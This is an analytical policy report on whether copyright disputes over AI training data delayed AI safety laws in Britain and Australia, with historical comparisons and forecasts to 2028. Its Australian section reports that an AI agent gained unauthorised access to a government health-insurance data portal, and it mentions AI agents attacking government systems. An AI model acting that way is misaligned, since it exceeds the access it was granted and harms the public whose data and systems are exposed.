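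These experiments found that stories about severe AI risks don't reliably reduce concern about immediate ones. They didn't test whether attention to immediate harms, such as those in disputes over training data, reduces concern about severe risks. Participants already thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harm than catastrophe, and more likely to do so. A widespread, settled concern may be harder to weaken than a speculative one, so immediate harms could more easily displace concern about severe risks than the reverse.

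Hoes and Gilardi already have most of the data for the reverse test, because one group in their experiment read only about immediate harms and then rated catastrophic ones. Their article gives no effect size for that comparison, but the data are public. The result would still be only indirect evidence about copyright, since the immediate harms the article names are biased decisions, misinformation, deepfake pornography and job losses. Reading five headlines also can't reproduce the effect of months of campaigning. Nobody seems to have tested whether reading about authors' lawsuits changes support for a safety law.

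### News coverage

People may be able to worry about a new risk without worrying less about others, but a front page has limited space. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, accepts that the Zurich experiments count against the simple claim that hearing about one risk makes people care less about another. It leaves open whether distraction affects what institutions fund, whom they consult and what regulators attend to. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential agendas for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

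British newspapers had a commercial reason to give copyright too much space, but the front pages they gave to the "Make It Fair" campaign probably displaced little coverage of AI safety. An editor who had dropped the campaign would more likely have run a story about taxes or football. The newspapers' quarrel with AI companies may even have made them keener to report the companies' other failings.

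By autumn 2026, severe AI risks were getting plenty of coverage that had nothing to do with copyright. According to Breese's *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (2026), the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon drew wide attention in Britain to superintelligence when he resigned, saying that AI companies were failing to act responsibly. There were also reports of AI agents attacking government systems in Australia, Canada and the United States. When Australia announced new safety rules in November, AFP's report in The Straits Times, *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026), mentioned copyright only in its last sentence.

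Researchers could test this channel by counting monthly stories on each subject and checking whether coverage of severe risk fell when coverage of copyright rose. They would have to account for events such as Coxon's resignation, which change the total amount of AI news.

### Britain's missing AI bill

Britain is the most likely example of copyright disputes crowding out AI safety in a legislature. In its 2024 manifesto, Labour promised binding rules for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models. In the King's Speech that July, which set out its legislative plans, the new government said only that it would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" (Jones, 2026, *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill*).

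Ministers planned a short bill requiring developers to share their most advanced models with the body now called the AI Security Institute, which tests models for the government. Computing's *IT Essentials* reported that they meant to introduce it in autumn 2024, missed that date, and later postponed it until the summer of 2025. Chambers' *UK AI Bill loading… considerations for in-house counsel* gives March 2025 as the original date. By either account, the bill was late before anyone reported that it would cover copyright.

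Copyright joined it during the fight over the data bill. On 22 May 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, asked MPs to reject the Lords' amendment on transparency. Hansard's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [Lords]* (2025), the official record of the debate, shows Kyle regretting that the copyright consultation and the data bill had "collided", and promising instead a comprehensive set of laws that both houses would endorse. When Bayo Alaba, a Labour MP, asked when the "promised AI and IP Bill" would arrive, Kyle would not give a date. He replied that the timetable was up to the King and the Leader of the House, the minister who manages the government's legislative programme.

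Several MPs objected to waiting for a later law. Caroline Dinenage, the Conservative chair of the culture committee, said it would come too late for many creative workers. Polly Billington, a Labour MP, wanted reserve powers in the data bill so that creators would not depend on a future bill. Kyle refused, saying the proposed powers came with no indication of how ministers should use them.

By 9 June 2025 the press was reporting that the AI bill would be "comprehensive", would include copyright rules for AI companies, and would not be ready until the following summer (Hockley, 2025, *UK delays AI bill at pivotal moment*). The next King's Speech, on 13 May 2026, contained no AI bill. Computer Weekly's *The upcoming King's Speech* had already complained that the government had produced "no bill, no consultation and very little comment" in 20 months.

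### How much of the delay copyright explains

Combining copyright and safety in one bill probably slowed it down. Ministers had little reason to write copyright rules before publishing the reports on copyright and AI that they had to give Parliament by March 2026. Once they had chosen a single comprehensive bill, the unrelated safety provisions had to wait for those reports too.

Copyright could also delay a bill that didn't mention it. Beeban Kidron's amendments had kept the data bill going back and forth between the two Houses for months, and ministers could expect peers to try the same with any bill on AI. The last four rounds of debate took only nine and a half hours, less than 1% of the time the House of Commons sits in a typical year. But a government has much less room for another bill that the Lords will defeat repeatedly and a minister will have to keep defending.

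The timing is still evidence against copyright as the main cause. Ministers had missed at least one deadline before they added copyright to the bill, although the same department was running the copyright consultation from December 2024 and may have been short of officials. The government's decision to give up its preferred copyright option in March 2026 is a better test. If the dispute had been the main obstacle, ministers could then have returned to the short bill on testing models, but two months later they had no AI bill. Creators still wanted transparency rules, so a short bill might have attracted their amendments, but fear of amendments can hardly explain why the government did not consult on its safety proposals.

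Ministers have since given a different reason. Constantin (2026) reported on 7 December, in *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could'*, that Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, had told the BBC that a British AI law could cut the country off from the newest models. The government had used much the same argument in March against applying copyright law to models trained abroad. On this account, copyright and safety legislation both stalled because Britain, a medium-sized country, fears losing access to American products.

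Another explanation for the delays is that AI was a low priority for the government. Liz Kendall, who succeeded Kyle as technology secretary in September 2025, wrote in *Prepare or decline* (Kendall, 2026) that Britain will only succeed on AI if it is a top priority for government, and that "This has not been the case so far." She is well placed to know, though former ministers have an interest in blaming the government's priorities. The change of prime minister from Keir Starmer to Andy Burnham can explain some of the delay in 2026, but none of the earlier delays.

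The evidence suggests that copyright disputes delayed the British bill by up to a year, from May 2025 to May 2026, but that ministers' reluctance to regulate model developers did more than the disputes to stop it. A determined government could have separated copyright from AI safety at any point.

### Copyright law as an excuse

In autumn 2026 copyright law also became an argument against safety legislation. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told an audience at Labour's party conference that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, because it lacked the energy and data centres to build it and copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. He therefore saw no reason to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

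John Buyers, a lawyer at CMS, told Breese that Narayan was overstating the position. A developer may train on its own or licensed material. One that trains on other people's material without a licence risks a civil suit by the owners but is unlikely to be committing a crime. A rich enough company could buy the licences.

The claim is even weaker as an argument about safety. British copyright law does little about a model that a company trains abroad and sells in Britain. It also applies regardless of what a model can do, so it would allow a dangerous model trained on licensed books but not a harmless one trained on pirated books. Creators have spent two years saying that British copyright law is strict but that nobody enforces it. The minister repeated the point about strictness and left out the lack of enforcement.

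The government's position has been inconsistent. On 12 October, within days of Breese's article, Narayan (2026) said in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* that ministers would "legislate wherever necessary". That month the government also proposed a new clause for its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Smith (2026) writes in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that the clause would give the government broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. Like Kidron, ministers were using a bill on another subject because no AI bill existed.

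*Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026 by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, identifies ten gaps in Britain's AI protections. These include having no legal powers to get access to models, no compulsory incident reporting, and no power to stop a dangerous system. Copyright is not one of the ten. As of early December, Britain has a proposed clause but no AI bill, and a minister rejects a national AI law.

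### Australia before the breach

Australia dealt with copyright first and then quickly turned to safety. In August 2025 the Productivity Commission, a government advisory body, raised the idea of a text and data mining exception for AI. Creators objected, and in October the attorney-general, Michelle Rowland, ruled it out. The government then discussed the remaining questions with a reference group of creators, media and technology companies. Copyright Agency's *Government response to Senate Adopting AI inquiry* (2026) lists three priorities: licensing arrangements, the legal status of works made with AI, and a cheaper way to enforce small claims.

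In July 2026 Anthony Albanese, Australia's prime minister, announced an Office of Artificial Intelligence in his department. It would coordinate national standards on energy, copyright, productivity, education and labour rights, according to SBS News' *Albanese reveals 'world-first' AI plan* (2026). Anthropic had said that its investment in Australia would depend on certainty about copyright policy, and Albanese answered that the right rules would attract investors. He also said that no company should train AI on Australian work unless the artist has control, including over the price, and that "Anything less, is theft".

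SBS's account of the plan mentions risks to children, extremist propaganda and national security, but nothing like a regulator for advanced models. The following month Parliament set up a committee of government and opposition members to examine AI.

### Australia after the breach

In September OpenAI disclosed that in June one of its AI agents had gained unauthorised access to a data portal linked to Australia's public health insurance system. The government commissioned a rapid review, and the incident gave the parliamentary committee an urgent issue to consider.

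On 12 October the committee sent Albanese a letter with early advice. It wanted independent experts inside the leading AI companies, early access to new models for security agencies, and an immediate review of how the government protects its data. Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) reported that the committee cited the breach as the reason for stronger safeguards. The committee separately asked for a review of copyright settings, saying that companies were training models overseas on Australian work without paying for it.

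A strict copyright rule would weaken one of the committee's safety measures without anybody in the copyright dispute intending it. The committee would have made early access for security agencies a condition of training models in Australia. Companies have little reason to train there while copyright law requires them to get permission, so the condition would have little effect unless the government relaxed that law or companies bought licences.

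The letter may be weaker evidence of Parliament's views than it appears. David Pocock, an independent senator on the committee, complained that an adviser in the prime minister's office had marked up a copy before it went out. The news agency AAP saw the notes, according to The Queenslander's *‘Political’ concerns after AI inquiry’s letter vetted* (2026). The committee's leaders, however, insisted that they were working independently. If the office was shaping the advice, the committee was partly recommending what the government already meant to do.

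On 10 November Albanese announced a law to set safety and security standards for every frontier AI company operating in Australia, with a regulator to enforce them. Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) lists the main duties: independent evaluation of models, security controls throughout development, and rapid notification of incidents. The notification duty responds to OpenAI's delay in reporting the June incident, which it did not do until September, when it wrote to a generic inbox that staff checked once a day. The government also accepted all 18 recommendations of the rapid review, including one to consider criminal penalties for the worst breaches of the rules.

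The committee's final report followed on 24 November with more than 40 recommendations. Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI* reported that the committee supported a safety regulator, which Albanese had already announced. The committee also said companies should pay creators whose work trains their models, and recommended an enforcement mechanism with penalties. None of the recommendations is law yet.

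| Date | Measure | Main trigger |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Government rules out a mining exception | Productivity Commission's idea and creators' objections |
| July 2026 | Office of Artificial Intelligence, and a promise that artists will control the use of their work | Data-centre investment and companies' requests for certainty on copyright |
| September 2026 | Rapid review of AI cyber breaches | OpenAI's disclosure |
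| October 2026 | Committee advises safety checks | OpenAI's disclosure |
| October 2026 | Committee advises a copyright review | Unpaid training overseas |
| 10 November 2026 | Plan for safety standards and a regulator | OpenAI's disclosure and the rapid review |
| 24 November 2026 | Committee recommends payment for creators, with penalties | Unpaid training |

### What moved faster

Copyright did not crowd out safety in Australia. The government had a plan for a regulator about two months after the disclosure, while the prime minister was still under heavy pressure over copyright. RedBridge's poll for the record labels came out in the middle of that period. There is also little sign that the training-data grievance helped the safety plan. The breach alone is enough to explain the plan, and the recommendations the government accepted came from a review of cyber breaches. At most, anger over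 copyright was one reason Parliament already had an AI committee when the news broke.

Creators have a better case that they lost out. In the same weeks, the government was considering ways to license works without each owner's agreement. Digital Creators Coalition (2026), an alliance of creative-industry groups, wrote to Albanese on 2 November to object to three of them: licensing quotas, statutory licensing (the law permits a use in return for a fee) and extended collective licensing (a collecting body's deal also covers non-members). The coalition accused the government of reversing its position within a month without any new facts. The safety scare may have made the reversal less noticeable, but AI companies had been asking for changes to copyright since before July, so the government had a motive apart from the scare.

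The final report did not settle the question for creators either. In *The certainty AI companies want is called a licence*, APRA AMCOS, which collects royalties for songwriters, welcomed a finding that creators must keep control of their work. But a right to payment is not the same as a right to refuse, and the lawyer Karnika Bansal argues that the hard question is still open (Bansal (2026), in *AI is learning from creators’ work*). Meanwhile, a large plaintiffs' law firm is testing interest in a class action.

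Australia handled copyright and AI safety separately for most of this period, with a reference group for copyright and a rapid review for the breach. Kyle's comprehensive bill would have combined the two, and its safety measures then had to wait for the copyright ones. Australia had a stronger reason to hurry because the agent had entered one of its government's systems. The proposed safety standards would apply to any frontier company operating in the country, wherever it trains its models, so Parliament can pass them before it decides how to pay songwriters.

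## What makes the grievance likely to last or fade

Australia still has to decide how to pay songwriters, and no government has yet found terms that both creators and AI companies accept. Earlier disputes over copying give some idea of how long such an argument can last and what ends it.

### The musicians' strike against records

On 1 August 1942 the American Federation of Musicians stopped its members from making commercial records. Radio stations and jukeboxes were playing records in place of live bands. The union's president, James Petrillo, believed that records had taken up to 60% of live music jobs, according to DownBeat (2024). The labels had hired and paid the musicians on those records, so the complaint was about replacement rather than consent.

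The labels released recordings they had stockpiled, then recorded singers with vocal groups instead of bands. The biggest companies held out until November 1944, and Petrillo refused President Roosevelt's written request to give way. The union eventually won contracts with more than 600 labels, which agreed to pay a royalty on every record sold. The royalties went into a fund that hired musicians, whether or not they had ever made a record, to play free public concerts. According to Jacobin's *When Musicians Went on Strike — and Won* (2022), the fund was the country's largest employer of musicians for decades.

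The victory provoked a reaction from Congress, which passed the Taft-Hartley Act in 1947 to restrict unions. One clause barred unions from making employers pay for services that nobody had performed. *The Silence Was Deafening*, by the musicians' union's New York branch, Local 802 AFM, traces that clause to Petrillo's strikes. The musicians struck again in 1948 and had to accept a fund under an independent trustee. The dispute lasted about 11 years, counting from 1937, when Petrillo briefly shut down Chicago's studios.

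### Home taping, web piracy and Google Books

In the early 1980s, record labels campaigned against listeners who copied albums onto blank cassettes. Digital recorders, which made near-perfect copies, then gave American labels and electronics makers a reason to bargain. The Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 protected home tapers from lawsuits and put a small levy on digital recorders and blank digital media, shared among labels, performers, songwriters and music publishers. It left out ordinary computers, which people soon used for most copying. Rosenblatt and Singer (2026) judge in *How Long Does It Take For Copyright Law To Catch Up* that the act had virtually no impact on the industry. Several European countries adopted broader levies, and many still collect them on devices such as phones.

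The Stop Online Piracy Act (SOPA) and the Protect IP Act (PIPA) were American bills against foreign websites that offered pirated films and music. Film studios and record labels wanted them, and members of both parties sponsored them. On 18 January 2012 Wikipedia closed its English site for a day, Google blacked out its logo, and millions of people signed petitions or contacted Congress. Two days later congressional leaders shelved both bills, eight months after senators introduced PIPA. Few people thought pirates should profit from other people's films, but the bills seemed to threaten websites that people used every day.

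Google began scanning library books in 2004 without asking their authors, and authors and publishers sued the following year. A settlement proposed in 2008 would have let Google sell access to out-of-print books unless the copyright owners opted out. Judge Denny Chin rejected it in 2011 and wrote that an opt-in version would ease many of the objections. The publishers settled in 2012, the authors lost on fair use in 2013 and again on appeal, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2016. Authors and librarians followed the case closely, but it never became a popular cause, and Congress passed no law in response.

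### Data privacy and the GDPR

Many more people worry about privacy than about copyright, and their concern led to a law. The European Commission proposed the GDPR in January 2012, and companies lobbied heavily to weaken it. In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for American intelligence, revealed that US agencies were collecting data from the big internet companies. The European Parliament approved its version in March 2014 by 621 votes to 10, and the law took effect in May 2018. Officials already had a bill when the scandal made privacy urgent. In Washington and London, creators have only proposals that the governments don't support.

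The GDPR did not end public concern about control over personal data. In the EU's Eurobarometer surveys, 67% of people who felt they lacked full control over their data online were worried about it in 2015, and 62% were in 2019. The regulation also did not settle the question of consent. Brookings' *The case for consent in the AI data gold rush* (2025) presents it as a model for opt-in rules on AI training, but consent is only one of the GDPR's lawful bases for processing data, and Meta trained on Europeans' posts without their consent.

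| Dispute | Who was aggrieved | Years as a live dispute | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musicians' recording bans | Working musicians | 1937–1948 | Royalties paid for free concerts |
| Home taping in the US | Labels and songwriters | About 1981–1992 | Levy with little effect |
| SOPA and PIPA | Film studios and labels | 2011–2012 | Congress shelved the bills |
| Google Books | Authors and publishers | 2005–2016 | Courts found fair use |
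| GDPR | Internet users generally | 2012–2018 | Law in force, concern remained |

### How far the comparison goes

Creators did not gain a new right to refuse in any of the four copying disputes. When they gained anything, it was money from a shared fund. But four cases are too few to show that such a right is unlikely. Even if they were a random sample, the true chance of winning one could be as high as 53%, because at that rate four failures in a row would still happen about one time in twenty (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05).

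The sample is also skewed toward famous disputes and leaves out grievances that died before anyone filed a suit or wrote a bill, so it probably overstates how long grievances last. Today's grievance should be easier to keep alive because creators are up against a few rich companies that most people distrust, while labels fighting home taping and piracy were up against their own customers.

In a more systematic study, Rosenblatt and Singer looked at six technologies that changed how people get music, from the phonograph to sites such as YouTube, and timed how long American copyright law took to settle after each became a mass medium. Records became a mass medium in 1901, but sound recordings did not get federal copyright until 1972. The shortest wait was eight years, for sites that host users' uploads.

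If the dispute over AI training data settled as fast as the fastest of the six disputes, counting from ChatGPT's release in November 2022, it would end in late 2030. This is only a rough guide, because the study covers one industry and the last important ruling or statute can only be identified afterwards.

### Licensing deals

Licensing could take the richest complainants out of the dispute. Rob Kelly, who tracks AI licensing deals, had logged 99 by September 2026, according to The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026). In November, Condé Nast, the publisher of *Vogue* and the *New Yorker*, became the latest large publisher to sign a multi-year deal with Meta (Davies, *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta*, 2026). The three biggest record companies also have arrangements with AI platforms, according to IT Brief Australia. A company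 with licensing income has less reason to pay for a campaign, but it also has a new reason to oppose any law that would let AI companies stop paying.

So far the deals haven't stopped the lawsuits. At the start of November, American newspapers were suing Brave, a browser and search company, and Canadian publishers were suing Anthropic (Tobitt, 2026, *Who's suing AI and who's signing latest*). Publishers are also organising to set terms together, and more than 40 new members have joined a group that writes standards for how AI companies use and pay for news (Stanciuc, 2026, *NYT, AFP and Economist join SPUR coalition on AI use of news*). Large owners are probably both suing and signing deals as part of the same negotiation over price.

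Kelly says that licensing deals increasingly leave out training. Publishers now tend to sell the use of their articles in chatbots' answers instead. Yahoo became the first licensee of a collective scheme that pays publishers according to how much of their content an AI product uses and whether it credits them (Deck, 2026, *Yahoo becomes first licensee of “Spotify-like” collective AI content licensing model*). Such deals suit a newspaper with new articles every day but do little for an illustrator whose pictures helped to train a model years ago.

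Academic authors have already found that fees for training go first to whoever owns the copyright. *AI licensing fees may bypass creators, University of Amsterdam paper argues* (Rijo, 2026) describes research into alternatives such as levies and rights to payment that authors would keep.

Digital music went through a similar change. A reporter called the Anthropic settlement "generative AI's Napster moment", a phrase that a panel of copyright specialists took up in *What's Past is Prologue* (2025). Courts stopped Napster, the first big file-sharing service, in 2001, but other services soon replaced it. *The economics of copyright and AI* (Peukert, 2025), a study for the European Parliament, cites evidence that anti-piracy laws in France and Sweden raised sales for less than six months. The turning point came when companies began to offer cheap, licensed services. Jonathan Dworkin of Universal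 Music agrees, and hopes that licensed AI products will beat unlicensed ones in the same way.

Streaming largely settled the dispute over online music for record labels, but many musicians now complain about how little it pays. If AI licensing goes the same way, individual creators will probably stay angry but lose their most powerful allies. The British campaign depended on newspapers' front pages and on trade bodies with paid staff, and it would have been much weaker if the newspapers had already settled with AI companies.

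### More users and more rulings

AI users are more relaxed about training than non-users, but this seems to be mostly because supporters took up AI sooner. SOPA suggests that growing use could still matter, because people who rely on a chatbot may fight a law that seems likely to take it away, even if they still believe that authors deserve payment. A payment rule that adds a little to the price would therefore be politically safer for creators than a permission rule that lets a court order a popular model off the market.

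A defeat in court can end a grievance, as in the Google Books case, or send it to the legislature. In 1908 the Supreme Court held that makers of player pianos owed composers nothing for the paper rolls that played their tunes. Congress reversed the result about a year later. The Copyright Act of 1909 gave composers control over mechanical copies, but once a composer had allowed one such copy, a compulsory licence let anyone else make one for a royalty fixed in the statute.

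Composers had an advantage that today's creators lack, because Congress had begun hearings on rewriting copyright law before the ruling. If the *New York Times* lost its case against OpenAI, publishers would turn to Congress, which the White House has asked not to interfere with the courts on fair use. If it won, AI companies would have a strong reason to ask Congress for an exception, and creators would have to defend their victory there. A mixed result is at least as likely, because judges decide fair use case by case, and it would keep both sides lobbying for years.

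### A statutory licence

A statutory licence would give AI companies access to everyone's work for a fee set by a public authority. Peukert, an economist at the University of Lausanne, modelled four policies: a free copyright exception, an exception with an opt-out, voluntary licensing and a statutory licence. The statutory licence came out best under most of his assumptions, because developers get broad access without having to find every owner and royalties give people a reason to keep creating. He ranks the exception with an opt-out last, because owners withdraw their works and nobody gets paid.

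Such a scheme could run into political trouble for two reasons. He concludes that users, rather than AI companies, would bear most of the cost of royalties, presumably through higher prices. He also designs payment to encourage future work, not to compensate people for what companies have already copied. This makes economic sense, because payment can't encourage people to create work that already exists. But the grievance over training data is largely about the past, so a scheme that paid only for new work would leave much of it unresolved.

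Open Future's *Sharing the Value of AI training* (2026) proposes a levy for Europe. Companies that sell access to models trained on publicly available content would pay a percentage of their EU revenue into a fund, wherever they had trained the models. In exchange, owners of that content could no longer opt out of training. Authors and performers would get a guaranteed share, as would institutions such as libraries and public broadcasters. The think tank consulted two European AI developers, Mistral and Black Forest Labs, and Mistral had already called for a levy, so part of the industry might accept one.

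Open Future has not set a rate, so the figures in this example are invented. If companies earned €20 billion a year from models in the EU and paid 3% of it, they would pay €600 million. If a third of that went to authors and performers, and nearly eight million European cultural workers shared it equally, each would get about €25 a year. That might satisfy people who mainly want companies to pay something, as the Australian focus groups did, but it would not replace a lost commission.

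Many organised rights holders would fight a statutory pool. In a letter to Australia's prime minister, News Media Alliance (2026) and its co-signatories said that it would reverse the default by letting companies take work without permission, and would destroy the growing market in voluntary licences. Rosenblatt and Singer report that the AFM, a musicians' union, once made a similar argument, opposing copyright in sound recordings partly because it feared that a fixed royalty would weaken musicians' bargaining power with labels.

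A government that chose a statutory licence to end the dispute could well prolong it for several years. India considered a statutory licence for AI training in 2026 but has not gone ahead, after opposition from creators, the technology sector and the US government, according to Digital Creators Coalition. The coalition has an interest in presenting the plan as a failure, but opposition from both sides also weakened Britain's opt-out proposal. In Australia, rights holders have already started a campaign, "Not theirs to take", which asks people to sign a petition and write to their member of parliament (The Point's *AI copyright carve-out would be a massive own goal for Australia* (2026)).

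### A learnright

Pasquale, Malone and Ting (2025), in *Copyright, Learnright, and Fair Use*, propose a "learnright", a new exclusive right to license the use of a work for AI training. It would be added to the existing rights in copyright, so owners would no longer depend on how courts apply fair use to training. They justify it on the grounds that AI systems process information faster and more cheaply than people. AI companies compare training to a person reading, but on this reasoning the law could treat the two differently without deciding whether a model "learns".

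Unlike a statutory licence, a learnright would let owners refuse to have their work used for training. Large rights holders would presumably prefer it for that reason, and AI companies would resist it. Pasquale and colleagues expect markets to share revenue fairly because AI can learn from many sources. But a developer with many sources can do without any particular one, which would keep the price of training on an ordinary novel low. Publishers might also ask authors to sign over the new right along with their existing ones. The learnright would then end the legal uncertainty but leave many individuals with the complaint they have now.

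### The case for the open web

Some people who sympathise with creators worry that stronger controls would do more harm than the copying. Macpherson and Tumadóttir (2026) wrote *Creating a New Internet Bargain to Preserve Fair Use* for Public Knowledge, an American digital-rights group, and Creative Commons, which publishes free licences for sharing work. They say that publishers on the open web let others use their pages in return for credit and visitors, and that AI answers broke this bargain because people can read a summary without visiting the source.

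Macpherson and Tumadóttir describe two reactions that reinforce each other. AI companies treat the web as free raw material and sign exclusive contracts for the best data. Rights holders defend themselves with blocks, lawsuits and licences. One report they cite found that 30% of scrapes ignored instructions in robots.txt, which gives publishers a reason to use stronger barriers. But a barrier against OpenAI can also keep out an archive, a university researcher or a small developer. Macpherson and Tumadóttir fear a web that works for the largest AI companies and rights holders and shuts out everybody else.

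Brookings starts from much the same facts and recommends opt-in consent, arguing that it would fit the traditional principles of copyright better and make companies build systems that respect creators' rights. Without a rule that companies obey, publishers will keep restricting access, but a strict opt-in rule would prevent training on the many pages whose owners never answer a request for consent. Open Future's levy would remove one reason to block access, since owners of public pages would get paid. The levy would not cover content behind paywalls, which owners could still license, so a publisher who expected better terms from licensing might put up a paywall.

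This disagreement could weaken the creators' coalition. Librarians, Wikipedia editors and academics dislike how AI companies have behaved, but many of them also opposed SOPA. If the remedy for training made articles and archives harder to access, some of them would probably campaign against it, and ordinary readers would notice the change. The grievance would last, but more people would oppose it.

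### Creators' jobs

Job losses are more likely than anything else to make the grievance grow. Peukert cites studies showing that demand for translation, writing and graphic design has fallen on freelance platforms, along with earnings. Demand for AI-related coding rose by 24% on one platform, so the losses are concentrated among the people who already complain about training. In open survey questions, many more people name jobs than copying as AI's biggest risk, and a campaign that linked the two issues could reach voters who have never thought about copyright.

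A union can keep pressing for consent and payment as long as it has contracts to renew, whereas a copyright campaign tends to lose its purpose once a bill or lawsuit ends. In 2026 the American Federation of Musicians (AFM) was bargaining with Sony, Universal, Warner and Hollywood Records over pay and over consent, compensation and credit when AI is used, according to Local 802 AFM (2026). Those labels own tens of thousands of hours of music that the union's members made, so the musicians need terms from the labels as well as from AI companies.

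Merging the two complaints would also change what creators ask for, since consent matters less to someone who is mainly worried about losing work. Petrillo's members asked for a fund that created paid performances. Creators today might ask for a similar fund, or for limits on replacing people with AI, and neither would require a law on training data.

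## Forecasts for safety legislation to the end of 2028

A grievance can last a decade and change very little, as the one over home taping did. The four forecasts below estimate how much the grievance over AI training data will affect AI law in the United States, Britain, the EU and Australia between 7 December 2026 and the end of 2028. Each probability is a judgement that starts from a base rate (how often something similar has happened so far) and adjusts for what is different now.

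| Forecast | Comes true if | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Payment law | One of the four enacts a law that makes developers get permission, or pay, to train AI on copyrighted works or personal data | 36% |
| Combined law | A single law contains that duty and also rules against severe harm from advanced models | 17% |
| Stalled bill | A minister, sponsor or committee chair drops a safety bill, or misses its announced date by six months, and publicly gives the copyright dispute as a main reason | 12% |
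| Top worry | In a national poll of at least 1,000 adults, 10% name training on people's work or data, in their own words, as their biggest worry about AI | 3% |

A law counts once it has passed, even if it takes effect later. Laws of American or Australian states and of individual EU countries don't count. A levy or compulsory licence fee counts as payment, but a duty to disclose training data, respect opt-outs or obey existing copyright law does not.

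### A law that requires permission or payment

None of the four jurisdictions has passed such a law in the four years since ChatGPT came out in November 2022, which makes 16 jurisdiction-years without a case. One common way to estimate a rate from zero cases is to count half a case, which gives 0.5/16, or about 3% a year in each jurisdiction. The forecast covers roughly eight more jurisdiction-years, so the expected number of laws is 0.25, and the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−0.25), or 22%.

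This treats the four places as alike, but they differ. The EU legislates slowly. The 2019 copyright directive took 31 months from the Commission's proposal to adoption, the AI Act took 38 and the GDPR took 51. The Commission is still reviewing the directive and has less than 25 months to propose a payment rule and get it adopted, so the forecast for the EU is 2%.

The forecast for the United States is also 2%. The White House wants the courts to settle whether training is fair use, and President Trump, whose term runs past the end of 2028, could veto a bill that settled it differently. Giella lists compulsory licensing among the options open to the new Congress, along with collective licensing, opt-outs and leaving the matter to judges, which requires no votes.

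Britain has an estimated 4% chance of passing a qualifying law by the end of 2028. Osborne Clarke's *Opted out* (2026) describes the government's March report as postponing the decisions, with every option still open and no dates for gathering more evidence. Extending the existing permission rule to models trained abroad would qualify, and ministers could still do that, but they declined to in March.

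Most of the probability comes from Australia. In July Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, promised that artists would keep control of their work and said, "Our laws will spell that out plain as day", according to Capital Brief's *Mandatory AI standards to hit parliament next year*. Bansal writes that the government is still consulting and that draft legislation should appear in early 2027. It is uncertain whether the legislation will cover copyright. In August the government was still consulting on whether creators needed further legislation at all, according to Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026).

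A reasonable guess is a 60% chance that the Australian government introduces a bill requiring payment or permission for AI training data and, if it does, a slightly better than even chance that the bill passes by the end of 2028. That gives Australia a 31% chance of passing such a law. If the four outcomes are independent, the chance of at least one law is 1 − 0.69 × 0.98 × 0.96 × 0.98, or 36%.

Labor's lack of a Senate majority lowers the odds of passage. Its Digital Duty of Care Act, an online safety law that also covers AI chatbots, passed the Senate by 36 votes to 23 on 25 November only after a deal with the Greens (McGuirk, 2026, *Australia passes online safety law*). The government had announced that law two years earlier. At the same pace, a law announced in July 2026 would pass in July 2028, and Australia has an election that year. However, Australia's 2021 law on payments for news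 took less than a year.

Labor may not need the Greens' votes on copyright. Cedar News' *Labor wins Coalition support for AI copyright change despite backlash* (2026) reported that the opposition Coalition supported a new way to compensate artists. The article probably refers to Coalition members of the parliamentary committee, who haven't promised to vote for any particular bill.

If this forecast comes true, many creators may regard the law as a defeat. In September David Pocock, an independent senator, tabled leaked consultation documents titled "AI on Australian Terms". Information Age's *Government's secret AI copyright proposals exposed* (2026) describes their two options. Under one, a company could train on any unprotected Australian material once it had made deals with enough rights companies. Under the other, it would make deals with collecting societies, which would also license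 non-members' work. Either way, creators who wanted to stay out would have to "digitally protect" their work.

Either option would make companies pay, so either would count. But both would weaken the existing requirement in Australian law to get permission. Michaelia Cash, the Coalition's legal spokesperson, called the plan a data-mining exception "with an opt-out bolted on".

### A safety law with a consent or payment duty

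At least three laws in these jurisdictions fit the definition of AI safety legislation.

| Safety law | Any duty on training data | Permission or payment |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (2024) | Yes: respect opt-outs and publish a summary | No |
| California SB 53 (2025) | No | No |
| New York RAISE Act (2025) | No | No |

By the strict count, then, none of the three safety laws carries such a duty. Three cases are weak evidence, because even if 63% of safety laws carried the duty, three in a row would lack it about one time in twenty (0.37³ ≈ 0.05). Adding one extra trial with half a success gives an estimate of (0 + 0.5)/(3 + 1), or 12.5%, for each new safety law. California's record suggests the true rate is no higher than that, since the state passed both a safety law and a training-data disclosure law but kept them separate.

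Australia has an estimated 75% chance of passing a new safety law by the end of 2028, because the government has announced a regulator and the OpenAI breach gave it a reason to hurry. Britain has an estimated 50% chance, mainly because of the proposed clause on inspecting AI companies in its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill.

The United States has an estimated 25% chance of enacting new AI safety legislation by the end of 2028. Members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills in the two chambers by September (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* describes a proposal that would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. But any bill that hasn't passed by January will have to be reintroduced. The EU, which already has its law, has an estimated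 10% chance of enacting new safety legislation in the same period.

| Place | New safety law by end of 2028 | With a training duty, at the base rate | With a training duty, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 75% | 9% | 15% |
| Britain | 50% | 6% | 1% |
| United States | 25% | 3% | 1% |
| EU | 10% | 1% | 0.5% |
| At least one | | 19% | 17% |

The adjustment hardly changes the total but moves nearly all of it to Australia. Britain's clause concerns access to AI systems, not copyright. American sponsors have mostly kept safety and consent in separate bills, and the White House opposes a federal rule on training.

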